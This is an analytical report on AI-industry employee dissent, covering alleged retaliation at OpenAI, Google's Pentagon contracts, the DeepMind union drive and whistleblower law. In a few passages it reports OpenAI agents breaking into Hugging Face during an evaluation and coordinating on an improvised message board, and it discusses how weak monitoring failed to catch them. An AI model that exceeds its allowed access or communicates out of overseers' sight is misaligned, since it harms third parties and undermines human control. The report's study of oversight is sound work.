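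The timing is embarrassing for OpenAI but doesn't show a motive, because a company can let evaluators in and still insist on deciding what they receive. The stronger criticism is that evaluators learn less if employees risk their jobs by speaking to them informally. This matters more here because METR and Redwood had only a few days of access.

Wang told those still at OpenAI that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside groups "could be next, without being told why." She is not neutral, but her point about not being told why holds even if OpenAI had excellent reasons. Employees who don't know which act OpenAI punished will sensibly avoid anything that might have been the cause, including conversations their managers would have approved. In the model of reporting, this raises q, employees' estimate of the chance of retaliation. OpenAI could have limited the damage by telling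 staff what kind of conduct it punished, without publishing the details.

### Why these cases rarely prove retaliation

Proving retaliation means showing that the company would have treated the person better if they had kept quiet. Neither a real breach of the rules nor a real objection is enough to settle this.

Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers, of whom 100 are outspoken about safety. Outspoken researchers talk to outsiders more often, so 10 of them break the rules on sharing information, compared with 18 of the other 900. The company discovers all 28 breaches.

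| | Outspoken researchers dismissed | Other researchers dismissed | Outspoken share of all dismissals |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company dismisses half of each group | 5 of 10 | 9 of 18 | 36% |
| The company is harsher on critics | 10 of 10 | 2 of 18 | 83% |

In the even-handed company, outspoken people make up 10 percent of researchers but 36 percent of dismissals, which would look like a purge to anyone who saw only the names of those dismissed. In the company that punishes critics, every dismissed critic did break a rule, so its spokesperson could truthfully cite a policy violation in each case. An outsider could tell the two companies apart only by seeing the breaches that did not lead to dismissal, which companies almost never disclose.

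Motives are also mixed within a single decision. An executive who finds a researcher tiresome may read an ambiguous chat log less generously without deciding to punish dissent. Gebru's managers had a paper, an ultimatum and an email to consider, and may not have known themselves which mattered most.

Public evidence tends to favor whoever is free to speak. Former employees can post their version the same day, while a company that answers in detail may expose confidential work, invade someone's privacy or invite a defamation suit. OpenAI's vagueness about Korbak, Wang and Balesni is therefore weak evidence that it has nothing to support its account. The company has the advantage before a court or regulator, however, because it holds nearly all the documents.

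The public record rarely includes people who leave quietly. Some may have accepted money to stay silent, and others may have known they had broken a rule. Seven disputes reported in newspapers therefore can't show how often frontier companies retaliate, or even whether OpenAI retaliates more than Google.

### Records that would settle the October dispute

Outsiders could settle much of the dispute over the three researchers with a few documents, most of which should exist if the accounts are true.

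| Question | Record |
|---|---|
| Did their safety work prompt the investigation? | The dated request to open it, with the name of the person who made it |
| Did Korbak go beyond his instructions? | His written authority to deal with METR, beside the messages OpenAI objects to |
| Did Balesni share anything sensitive? | The documents he sent out, the internal originals and his managers' replies |
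| Did Wang try to give up the access? | Her IT request, the mailbox's access log and her message to the executive |
| Did OpenAI punish others equally? | An anonymized list of similar breaches and penalties over several years |
| What did the decision-makers have in mind? | Their messages to each other before the dismissals |

Wang's account would be the quickest to test, because an hour with three records could probably settle it. If the request to IT came before the sensitive email, and she messaged the executive within minutes of the email, that incident alone would look like a poor reason to dismiss her. If the log shows that she opened the mailbox repeatedly, OpenAI's claim of several violations becomes much more believable.

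The last two rows of the table would be harder to fill, because someone would have to judge which breaches are similar enough to compare fairly, and cautious executives don't write down bad motives. A court could order the company to produce the documents. The SSC, which received the letter, could also appoint an investigator with no ties to the managers involved and publish only the conclusions, to protect trade secrets.

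### Objections that changed a decision, and one that didn't

OpenAI's own researchers prompted the delay of GPT-6.1 Astra three days before the dismissals became public, which supports the company's statement that it does not punish people simply for objecting. But executives had other reasons for caution, since they were due at the White House the next day. The objection may have succeeded partly because delay had unusually few drawbacks that week.

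Mira Murati's insistence on a review of GPT-4 Turbo is better documented, but she was senior enough to arrange it herself. Balesni's work falls somewhere between the two. According to Koch et al., he said he had worked with OpenAI's executives and board on a commitment by several companies to keep AI reasoning understandable to people. If that is right, a researcher well below the top won support for a safety measure that might reduce performance, and lost his job while still working on it.

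Two other OpenAI employees had much less success. Months before the Hugging Face break-in, they warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. According to the House Democrats' letter, which cites the *New York Times*, the executives replied that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time. Constantin adds that OpenAI didn't mention these warnings when it answered an earlier letter from Casar in August.

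Executives heard these employees and overruled them. The employees' warning also changes how the break-in should be understood. The on-call staff made their own decision to let an evaluation continue on June 27, but executives had apparently known for months that monitoring was limited.

On the day the Democrats sent their letter, OpenAI announced that its new monitors, when run on records of the incident, flagged the break-in more than 30 hours before it happened. The engineers built the monitors knowing what they had to catch, so the test probably overstates how well they would have worked at the time. Still, even a fraction of that warning might have been enough to stop the agents, and the two employees had asked for better monitoring while there was still time to build it.

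## What petitions and union campaigns have achieved

The OpenAI researchers whose concerns delayed GPT-6.1 Astra had evidence about a particular model, while Google employees opposing military contracts have relied more on the number of people who signed their letters. In 2018, about 4,000 employees signed a letter against a Pentagon project, and Google let the contract lapse. In 2026, more than 600 signed a letter against a classified Pentagon agreement, and Google went ahead with it within hours.

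### Project Maven

Many Google employees learned from colleagues that the company was involved in Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone video. According to AI Now Institute's *The Great Google Revolt*, engineer Liz Fong-Jones drew attention to Google's involvement in an internal blog post, and many engineers came to fear that the military would use the technology to choose whom to kill. Meredith Whittaker, who led a research group at Google, thought that if the company had taken part without any internal dissent, "we would have crossed a significant line".

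Besides ending one contract, the protests led Google to publish AI principles in 2018 that listed uses it would not pursue, including weapons whose main purpose is to injure people. Google also dropped its bid for a $10 billion Pentagon contract that year. *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Alex Turner's account of his later campaign, attributes that decision to the principles.

These gains had limits. The Pentagon continued Project Maven with other contractors, so the petition mainly changed who did the work. Staff had also won a set of principles, but Google wrote them and could rewrite them. In February 2025, less than seven years after adopting them, it removed the bans on weapons and surveillance.

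### The 2026 agreement

In early 2026 the Pentagon pressed AI companies to let it use their models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to give up its limits on autonomous weapons and surveillance, and the government labeled it a "supply chain risk", which threatened its business with military contractors. OpenAI reached an agreement in February, while Google negotiated for two more months.

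More than 600 Google employees, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, asked chief executive Sundar Pichai to refuse classified work. Google signed the deal hours later, on April 27, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. It described the deal as an amendment to an existing contract.

Turner quotes press reports that give some of the agreement's terms. The agreement allows "any lawful government purpose" and requires Google to help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks. Both sides agree that the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But Google has no right to veto lawful operational decisions, so it would have trouble enforcing either limit.

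Turner wrote in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* that Google never announced the deal internally, and that he learned of it at 11:45 p.m. from a group chat on Signal. Companies often have good reasons to negotiate a classified contract in private, but those reasons don't explain why Google left its staff to learn of a signed deal from the news and from each other.

### The routes Turner tried

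Turner's campaign began in January as an attempt to stop Google selling cloud services to US immigration enforcement, and grew to target the Pentagon deal. He had little faith in ordinary petitions, because Google had already ignored a large one about immigration enforcement. He also doubted that the company would care if 100 research engineers quit. He thought a few people Google could not replace might sway Pichai, and that perhaps Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist, could do so alone.

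| When in 2026 | What Turner tried | What answer he got |
|---|---|---|
| February | Emailed the heads of Google, Google DeepMind and Google Cloud about immigration enforcement, at Dean's suggestion | None of them replied |
| From late February | Argued against the deal in an internal discussion channel | More than 125 colleagues marked one post with a heart |
| Late February | Organized a petition asking Dean to do everything he could to stop a deal without limits; about 250 people signed | Dean did not publicly oppose a Google deal |
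| March | Asked Dean to sign a court brief supporting Anthropic | Dean signed |
| March | Urged Google's lawyers to file a brief too | Google filed none, though Microsoft did |
| March | Warned senior managers in a memo that Google would give in | They insisted that it would not |
| March 17 | Had lunch with Dean and proposed that he lead a review body for military contracts | Dean did not take up the idea |
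| April | Sent chief executive Demis Hassabis a 25-page proposal | Hassabis referred it to two senior policy staff, who never gave a verdict |
| Late April | Signed the letter to Pichai with more than 600 others | Google signed the deal |

The 25-page proposal was fairly modest. It would have required human control over the choice of targets and banned using AI to profile people in bulk. A review body of seven senior employees, two of them from the cloud business that sells to the military, would have advised on contracts and could have delayed a contract for at most ten days. Executives could have overruled it, but a yearly report to all AI staff would have disclosed any overrides.

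Turner sent this to the policy staff whom Hassabis had named and reminded them a few days later. One referred him to more junior colleagues, who seemed enthusiastic but said an answer would take months. He told the senior staff that the deal might be signed before then and offered to fly from San Francisco to London to answer questions, but they didn't reply.

It is unclear whether Google considered Turner's proposal and rejected it or never considered it. If Google had refused in writing, Turner would have known which, and he might have been able to respond to its reasons. The managers' assurances may have done more harm than Google's silence, because employees who believe no deal is coming have little reason to organize against one.

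This account comes from Turner alone, and he wants readers to conclude that Google behaved badly. He left out what people told him in private and warns that nobody can check how he describes those conversations. He also infers, without direct evidence, that Dean never threatened to resign, arguing that such a threat would have secured at least some binding limits in the agreement. He may be right, but Dean could also have made the threat and Pichai could have refused to give in.

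### Google's case

Google told its employees that giving the military access to its commercial models, on "industry-standard" terms, was a responsible way to support national security. Hassabis defended such work in an interview, saying that the world had become more dangerous, nobody could take the success of democratic values for granted, and Google therefore needed to work with governments. He also said that "nothing's changed about our principles", because Google had always required a project's benefits to substantially outweigh the risk of harm.

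The argument about democracies is serious, and 600 signatures don't refute it. The claim that nothing changed is much weaker, because before 2025 Google's principles ruled out certain uses in advance, and afterwards the company judged them case by case.

Google still sometimes turns down military work when it judges each case separately. In February 2026 it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms, although its entry had been among the successful ones. Google officially cited a lack of resources, but Bloomberg saw records showing that the withdrawal came after an internal ethics review. Google may have fewer chances to refuse under the April agreement, because it won't necessarily know what the military is doing with its models.

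### Why the results differed

Far fewer people signed in 2026, and Google's parent company had roughly doubled its workforce since 2018, so the share of employees who signed fell more than tenfold. Executives can more easily dismiss a small minority. But the number of signatures also depended on how long people had to sign. The letter to Pichai circulated in the last days before the deal, whereas the Maven protest built over months.

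Google's staff can still produce a large petition. In July 2026 more than 4,500 employees asked for protection from layoffs, according to TechSpot's *Over 4,500 Google workers demand layoff protections* (2026). That is over seven times as many as signed the letter to Pichai. A general fear of signing petitions can't explain the gap, though employees may feel safer asking to keep their jobs than opposing the Pentagon.

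The labor market had also turned against most technology workers. The Next Web noted that Meta and Microsoft had together cut 23,000 jobs while raising their spending on AI. Top AI researchers were in a different position. When Dean and three colleagues decided to leave in August, Pichai tried over several meetings to keep them. Turner was probably right that people like Dean had the most leverage, but as far as is publicly known, none of them used it against the deal, so the 2026 result doesn't show what would have happened if they had. At OpenAI in 2023, by contrast, nearly the whole staff threatened to leave.

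Refusing the Pentagon was much riskier for a company in 2026 than in 2018, when Google mainly stood to lose business. The government had just tried to punish Anthropic, and a Pentagon memo gave AI contractors until July 8 to accept contracts for any lawful use. Google was also fighting the government over its alleged monopolies. This pressure is probably the most important difference, but it did not make the outcome inevitable, since Anthropic refused under worse pressure and survived. A judge called the label the government had applied to Anthropic "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation".

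The military also had plenty of other suppliers. AFP's *Google DeepMind UK staff move to unionise over military AI use* (2026) reports that the Pentagon announced agreements with Google and six other AI companies in the week before May 5. Turner accepts that the Pentagon would have rejected his terms and that xAI would have supplied it anyway. He thinks a refusal by Google might have encouraged others to refuse, but nobody can test that now.

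The two cases also differed in what employees knew and when. The Maven contract was already running when they found out about it, but it had an end date, so Google could satisfy them by letting it expire, without breaking a promise to the Pentagon. In 2026 they had known for two months that a deal was possible, but they didn't know its terms or when Google would sign. Earlier notice would have allowed more people to sign a better-informed letter, though Pichai might still not have acted on it.

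The 2018 protest affected the 2026 negotiations. The *New York Times* reported in March that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped a contract after staff protests. The brief that Dean and other Google researchers signed for Anthropic added to the worry. Turner had recruited 8 of the 18 signatories from Google DeepMind, so he can reasonably claim to have made the Pentagon more hesitant. But this may have backfired, because a customer that fears its supplier will back out has good reason to insist on a contract that gives the supplier no veto.

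All these differences made a refusal harder in 2026, so two campaigns are too few to tell which mattered most. They also can't settle whether automation weakens staff, as Andreas Kirsch argues, because staff leverage could have fallen between 2018 and 2026 for several other reasons. In early 2026, Anthropic refused despite facing the same government and competitors as Google, and Google itself withdrew from the drone contest. Executives evidently had some freedom to say no, but neither decision is known to have resulted from a staff petition.

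### The people who resigned

Turner left on June 9 without another job. That month René Mayrhofer, a director who worked on Android security, also resigned over the deal. Collins (2026) reported in *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* that Mayrhofer considered the decision "unavoidable". By August several employees had publicly said they left because of the April deal, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026).

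Dean doesn't clearly belong with them. He signed a pledge in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons, and Turner praised him for honoring it by leaving. But Dean said he wanted the fun and freedom of a startup, and Turner admits that no public evidence connects his departure to the Pentagon. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Hassabis gave up the title of chief executive and became chairman when Dean left, and attributes the changes to delayed models and tired staff as well as the fight over defense contracts.

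Sofia Liguori, who joined Google DeepMind in 2023 to work on AI for electrical grids, resigned in October. She had begun to doubt the company when she learned of Project Nimbus, its contract to supply cloud and AI services to Israel. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026), published in The Intercept, reports that she stopped working the day after news of the April Pentagon deal, using sick leave and holiday. In a farewell letter, she urged her colleagues to "stay human".

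By publishing her employment contract, Liguori may have won a concession that the petitions did not. The contract forbids researchers to share negative opinions of Google DeepMind for the rest of their lives. After publicity that included a BBC report, the company was considering changing such clauses in existing contracts too, according to Steinhorn. If it does, researchers worried about a dangerous model will be freer to speak. Liguori had left over military work, however, and the company has not changed the Pentagon agreement.

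Her departure also hurt the colleagues who stayed, because she had been active in the union drive and left before they could vote on it.

### The union drive in Britain

Google DeepMind's London staff began to organize formally a week after the Pentagon deal. Organizers say that if they succeed, theirs will be the first recognized union at a frontier AI company.

1. **A members' vote.** Staff who already belonged to the Communication Workers Union voted by 98 percent to seek recognition, meaning that Google would accept the union as their representative in negotiations.
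2. **A request.** On May 5 the staff asked Google to recognize that union and another, Unite. The company had ten working days to answer.
3. **A refusal and an offer of talks.** Google declined on May 20 but agreed to talks through a state-backed conciliation service. According to Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026), this opened a period of 20 working days, which the two sides could extend.
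4. **An application.** In November 2026 the unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, which can order an employer to recognize a union, to clear the way for a ballot at Google DeepMind, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of a report in WIRED. The Central Arbitration Committee's *CAC Outcome* (2025) concerns an earlier application by the same two unions at Google UK.
5. **A ballot.** Staff were still waiting for the vote on December 1, when Steinhorn reported that it would take place soon.

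The 98 percent shows that the union's members were united, but it gives little idea of what everyone else thinks. The Communication Workers Union's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026) presents the offer of talks as a historic first. Google could equally say that it refused the request and followed the legal procedure.

Union recognition ballots have been much easier to win since April 2026. Before then, a union first had to show that most of the workers it wanted to represent were likely to support recognition. It then needed a majority of the votes, including at least 40 percent of all those workers. According to the government notice *New changes due to the Employment Rights Act 2025*, the advance test and the 40 percent threshold have been removed, and a simple majority of votes cast is enough. At least 10 percent of the workers must still belong to the union, according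 to the law firm Burges Salmon, though ministers may cut this to as little as 2 percent.

Steinhorn puts the group at 1,200 people, while Computer Weekly and others reported about 1,000 or more in May. With 1,200, the unions need 120 members to pass the first test. The organizers hope more than half the office will vote. If 600 people did, 301 votes would win, or about a quarter of the staff. Under the old rule, the unions would have needed 480. A narrow win on a low turnout would be legally enough, but Google could fairly question how many researchers the unions spoke for.

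Unions sometimes lose recognition cases. The Central Arbitration Committee declared in its *Recognition Decision* (2026) that the Communication Workers Union was not entitled to recognition at an Apple store in Cambridge, more than a year after the union had applied. Stan (2026) reports in *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* that Google agreed in November to let another union, Prospect, recruit at its British offices, after a new law gave unions a right to enter workplaces.

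### What Google would have to discuss

Particle News' *Google DeepMind Staff in London Launch Union Drive Over Military AI Deals* lists three demands from the organizers: a renewed ban on AI for weapons and mass surveillance, independent ethics oversight, and a right for employees to refuse projects on moral grounds. The Communication Workers Union has gone further, calling for an end to any use of Google's AI by the American and Israeli militaries.

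Recognition would not force Google to negotiate any of these. In Britain, recognition imposed by the Central Arbitration Committee covers only pay, hours and holidays unless the two sides agree to add other subjects. Google listed the same three subjects when it turned the unions down, according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). The unions have accepted this scope in writing, since Unite the Union's *Petition in Support of Union Recognition at Google UK* asks only for bargaining on "Pay, Hours & Holidays". Even on those subjects, an employer has to negotiate but doesn't have to agree.

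So management's legal argument looks sound, and a union that wins the ballot will still have to persuade Google to discuss military work, perhaps by offering to give way on pay. The right to refuse a project is the demand most likely to succeed, because it is a small concession for the company and resembles an ordinary working condition. In ZNetwork's *AI Workers Against the War Machine*, union members ask to be allowed to step away from work that violates their morals, and point out that much of what they do, such as predicting extreme weather, is harmless.

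But a right to refuse does more to protect an employee's conscience than to change what the company does. If 30 of the 1,200 declined to work on a military system, Google could give the work to someone else. An independent oversight body could have more effect, depending on who sat on it and whether it could delay a contract.

A recognized union might also make protest safer. In May an AI engineer brought a legal claim against Google, alleging that it unfairly dismissed him after he handed out flyers at its London offices about its work for the Israeli government (Booth, 2026, *AI engineer says Google unfairly sacked him after he protested*). The Next Web argued that Google removes employees who object publicly. Turner, however, organized a petition, criticized the company in front of colleagues and messaged its chief executive, and he left by his own choice. Google may treat arguments in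 an internal channel differently from flyers handed out at its offices.

### OpenAI's agreement and the July petition

OpenAI's employees had less time to react to a Pentagon agreement than Google's did. The company announced its deal on Friday, February 27, the day Anthropic's deadline ran out and two days after Turner read about the ultimatum in the news. It is unclear whether OpenAI told its staff before it told the public, or consulted any of them. The company claimed that its agreement included the same limits on weapons and surveillance that Anthropic had demanded, but some analysts found wide loopholes in the wording.

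About ten days later, some OpenAI researchers responded by signing the same court brief as Dean. They were publicly supporting a competitor's right to refuse terms, even though their own company had just benefited from Anthropic's refusal. This was not quite the same as opposing OpenAI's decision to accept a deal, and there is no sign that it changed OpenAI's agreement.

Washenko (2026) reports in *AI company employees petition US government for regulation* that about a thousand workers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies petitioned the US government for regulation. The petition became public on July 28, a week after OpenAI admitted that its models had broken into Hugging Face.

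Most petitions to a single company fail because an executive can always answer that a competitor will do the work if the company holds back. A law that binds every company removes that excuse, and employees of competing companies can petition the government for it together. But Congress is even less obliged to listen to them than their employers are. The White House reached its accord on outside evaluators two months later, but the Hugging Face break-in and letters from members of Congress had also increased the pressure by then, so nobody can say how much the petition contributed.

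### Military contracts and safety decisions

Petitions are better suited to military contracts than to most safety decisions. Anyone at Google could understand the Pentagon deal and form an opinion of it, and the negotiations lasted long enough for people to organize. A petition would not have helped on Saturday, June 27, when a handful of on-call staff at OpenAI had to interpret a confusing alert and decided not to stop the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

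Neither the Maven letter nor the 2026 letter to Pichai asked a company to delay a particular model, so their results are weak evidence of whether employees could stop a dangerous release. The three OpenAI researchers who lost their jobs in October had pressed for a slower pace and for models that people can monitor, but they worked through executives, directors and outside evaluators rather than a mass campaign.

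The two subjects overlap. Google DeepMind relies partly on reading a model's written reasoning to catch signs of deception. Turner argues that a classified military network, cut off from Google's systems, would by default have nobody trained to do this. He is guessing about how the military will run the model, and the Pentagon could train its own people. But a contract that obliges Google to adjust safety filters on request is partly a safety decision, and it would be reasonable to let the people who built the filters review it before Google signs.

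For a union that cared about safety, a right to refuse would be most useful if testers had it. If a company's rules required a named tester to sign the results before a release, and the tester could decline without punishment, one refusal could delay a model. Google DeepMind's organizers have concentrated on military work instead. One of them told Steinhorn that some Anthropic employees were also becoming more open to organizing, partly because they worried that the company's governance could concentrate power. That claim is secondhand, but a campaign over governance would more directly address who decides when a model is safe enough to release.

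## What the law protects

Most American whistleblower laws for private companies protect people who report illegal conduct. The signatories of the Right to Warn letter complained that these laws did not help them because many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal. A company may break no law by releasing a dangerous model, and an employee who warns the government about it may have no protection from dismissal.

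According to *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026), American law doesn't generally require a company to disclose alarming behavior that it finds in testing, unless the behavior exposes personal data, harms consumers, affects investors or triggers an industry-specific rule. A regulator may therefore learn of a bad test result only if an employee reports it.

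### The standards that decide a case

A law that covers dangers as well as crimes has to define what counts as a danger. The usual American wording, a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, comes from the Whistleblower Protection Act, which covers federal employees but not the staff of private companies. Courts consider how likely the harm is, how soon it could happen and how serious it would be. A memo warning that AI might one day end civilization is not specific enough to meet this standard, but one reporting that a model due for release on Friday gave usable instructions for growing a dangerous virus in 14 of 20 trials probably is.

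A warning can be protected even if the harm it describes is not catastrophic. Teresa Chambers, then chief of the US Park Police, told the *Washington Post* in 2003 that she had too few officers to keep parks and roads safe. The Interior Department dismissed her the next year. A federal appeals court later treated her warning about thin patrols on a parkway as protected, and she got her job back in 2011. If an AI tester took as long to win reinstatement, the model would be obsolete long before the tester returned to work.

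Most of these laws also require a *reasonable belief*. The employee must honestly believe that the danger or violation exists, and someone with the same facts and training must be able to reach the same conclusion. A tester who meets this standard is protected even if the belief turns out to be wrong, because requiring proof would discourage people from reporting dangers they could not yet prove.

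Many employment contracts include a *forced arbitration* clause, which sends disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. Arbitration is often confidential, so colleagues and regulators may never hear that a company punished an employee for raising a warning. A law that bars forced arbitration lets the employee sue in open court even if they signed such a clause.

### California's SB 53

California has gone further than Congress with SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which the governor signed in September 2025. The act builds on an older state law that protects employees in any industry who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of law.

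SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and bars them from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that the older law protects any employee who reports a breach of these duties to the government. An employee who knows that a published safety claim is false can now report it, but only to the authorities.

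For dangers that break no law, SB 53 protects a smaller group, "covered employees", whom the text published by FindLaw defines as those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". LawAI thinks a court could read this broadly enough to include anyone who works on information security, because a harmful theft of model weights counts as a critical safety incident. A narrow reading might include only the team that handles catastrophic risks. An engineer who trains models and notices something strange can't know which reading a court will choose.

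The danger must also come from a "catastrophic risk". This means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so in one of three ways:

- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- by carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be a serious crime if a person committed it, with no meaningful human oversight
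- by evading the control of its developer or user.

The risk of a model shutting down hospital computers across a state could qualify under the law if the model might do this unsupervised. LawAI reads the law as excluding that risk if criminals would direct the attack, regardless of how many patients die. A tester may have no way of knowing whether unsupervised action or a criminal attack is more likely.

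The statute's numerical thresholds are precise but hard to apply to a risk. A 1 percent chance of killing 10,000 people amounts to 100 expected deaths, and the statute has no formula for deciding whether such a chance is "material". LawAI worries that employees will stay silent because they can't do the calculation, and points out that a danger to 49 people would not qualify.

A covered employee may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. LawAI doubts that "federal authority" includes members of Congress. Companies may not make contracts that prevent these reports, and must tell covered employees about their rights.

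Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also run an anonymous internal reporting process. The operative section, also on FindLaw, requires the company to give the person who made a report monthly updates. The company must also share reports and its responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter, except any officer or director the report accuses.

The quarterly rule addresses a weakness, since directors otherwise depend on managers to pass warnings on, but a quarter can be too long to wait. OpenAI's agents began using their improvised message board on May 12, 2026, and Hugging Face announced the break-in 65 days later. A company that received a warning on the first day could have followed the rule and still told its directors only after the break-in.

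Anonymity has limits too. LawAI notes that the statute doesn't explicitly forbid managers from trying to find out who wrote a report. An employee needs only good faith to use the channel, but needs "reasonable cause" to win a retaliation claim. An employee could therefore use the channel properly, be identified, and still lose a retaliation case.

The rules on proof favor employees more. The employee must show that reporting probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons. A company that dismisses outspoken researchers for breaches it forgives in others would find this difficult, even if those researchers had all broken a rule. To defend itself, it might have to produce its records of similar breaches, which outsiders almost never see.

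A court can order temporary relief before trial, such as reinstating the employee. When deciding, it must consider the effect on colleagues who might otherwise be afraid to report. It can also award legal fees to an employee who wins. The state's own penalty is much weaker. LawAI puts the maximum fine for retaliation at $10,000, while other violations of SB 53 carry fines of up to $1 million each.

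### What the amendments removed

Earlier versions of SB 53 protected employees generally, according to an early analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee. Later amendments limited the protections to employees whose jobs involve critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late changes also weakened safeguards that critics wanted.

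The amendments didn't all favor companies. A draft on LegiPlex set the casualty threshold at more than 100 people, and the final law lowered it to more than 50. Earlier versions also protected reports of misstatements about risk. Employees can still report these misstatements because SB 53 made them illegal.

The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee listed Anthropic among the bill's supporters, while the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it. Three other business groups opposed it unless legislators amended it. Those positions don't show who asked for the narrower definition of an employee.

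### New York

New York already had a broader law. Section 740 of its Labor Law protects employees, former employees and independent contractors in any industry who report a violation of law or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. LawAI says that significant harm to even one person can qualify as such a danger.

New York's law normally requires a worker to make a good-faith effort to tell the employer before going to a public body. The exceptions include an imminent and serious danger, and a reasonable fear that the employer would destroy evidence. California, by contrast, lets a covered employee go straight to the attorney general.

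New York's frontier AI law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, takes effect on January 1, 2027. It requires large developers to disclose their safety measures and quickly report safety incidents. Once it is in force, an employee who finds that a company has hidden an incident can report a violation of law without having to show how dangerous the incident was.

In September 2026 New York Attorney General Letitia James asked AI workers to report unsafe or illegal practices through a website that accepts anonymous complaints. According to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026), the appeal named no company or investigation. Anyone with inside knowledge may use the site, but a tester who works in San Francisco probably can't rely on New York's employment law if the company finds out. The attorney general's enforcement powers mainly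 concern illegal conduct such as fraud, hacking and poor data security, so her office may welcome a warning about a lawful danger but be unable to do much about it.

### The European Union

Article 87 of the AI Act extends the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive to reports of breaches of the Act. This extension has applied since August 2, 2026. Before then, a report about AI could qualify only if it concerned another area of EU law that the directive covered, such as product safety or data protection.

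The directive protects a wide range of people, including contractors, volunteers and shareholders. It also protects relatives who could suffer retaliation at work. LawAI regrets that California left relatives out, because both partners in a Bay Area couple often work in AI.

In the EU, a report must concern a breach of the law to be protected, so a danger alone is not enough. But the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. An employee who reasonably thinks a company has ignored a serious danger could report a failure to meet that duty. A broad duty on the company can therefore protect many of the same reports as a broad whistleblower law.

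Google DeepMind's London staff are outside the EU, so these rules don't cover them. Britain's whistleblower law has long protected workers who report a danger to someone's health or safety, even if no one has broken the law.

### Securities law

American securities law already overrides some gag clauses. Rule 21F-17 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) forbids anyone to obstruct a person from reporting a possible securities violation to the agency, including by enforcing a confidentiality agreement. The SEC has applied the rule to private companies as well as listed ones, so the rule can cover exit agreements like OpenAI's old one. But it protects only communication with the SEC, so it wouldn't free a former tester to tell a reporter or a health official about a dangerous model.

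The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed after the Enron scandal, protects employees of listed companies from retaliation. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* explains that the act may cover AI staff who report shareholder fraud or violations of SEC rules. Anthropic's employees gained this protection when the company listed in November 2026, while OpenAI is still private.

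A safety problem becomes a securities problem if the company has misled investors about it. If a prospectus claimed that no model had ever escaped its test environment, an employee who knew otherwise could report the false statement. The employee would have a much weaker case if the company had warned investors about that danger.

### The federal bills

Three Republican and three Democratic senators introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) in May 2025. It would protect current and former employees and contractors who report any of the following:

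- a violation of federal law connected with AI
- a security weakness that could let someone steal advanced AI technology
- a company's "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security.

Under the bill, employees could report to regulators, law enforcement, any member or committee of Congress, a supervisor, or a colleague with authority to act. The memo Leopold Aschenbrenner sent to OpenAI's directors about weak protection against foreign spies would probably have qualified as a security report. The document he sent to three outside researchers would not have, because they aren't among the recipients the bill covers.

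An employee who suffered retaliation would complain to the Department of Labor and could take the case to a federal jury if the department hadn't decided it within 180 days. An employee who won would get their job back, twice their lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. No contract could waive these rights or force the employee into arbitration.

The bill would give an employee up to six years to sue, but the employee would have to complain to the department first. The bill borrows the procedure for that complaint from an aviation law with a 90-day deadline. Unless Congress clarifies the text, someone who spends four months looking for a lawyer might lose the right to complain.

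Critics who support the bill object most to the words "failure to appropriately respond". Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) argue in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that an employee would have to prove both the danger and the inadequacy of the response, while a company could point to almost any action as an appropriate response. Managers who are still considering a tester's warning the day before a release can also say that they haven't yet failed to respond. The wording does have a sensible purpose, since a company already fixing a problem can fairly complain if an employee reports it anyway. Congress could serve that purpose by letting a company show, when the department or a court sets compensation, that it acted promptly.

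The bill also doesn't mention equity. Suppose a researcher earns a $400,000 salary and would have received $2 million in shares in the year after being dismissed. If a court counted only the salary, double back pay for that year would be $800,000, far less than the $2.4 million the researcher lost. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to cover equity explicitly and to forbid companies from threatening an employee's visa. They also propose fines of up to 1 percent of a company's worldwide annual revenue. A company with $20 billion in revenue could be fined up to $200 million per violation, compared with $10,000 in California.

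In June 2026 Senators Chuck Grassley and Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). Sayidali and colleagues thought this gave the proposal its best chance of a vote, because Congress treats the defense bill as one it must pass. The bill was still before Congress in early December.

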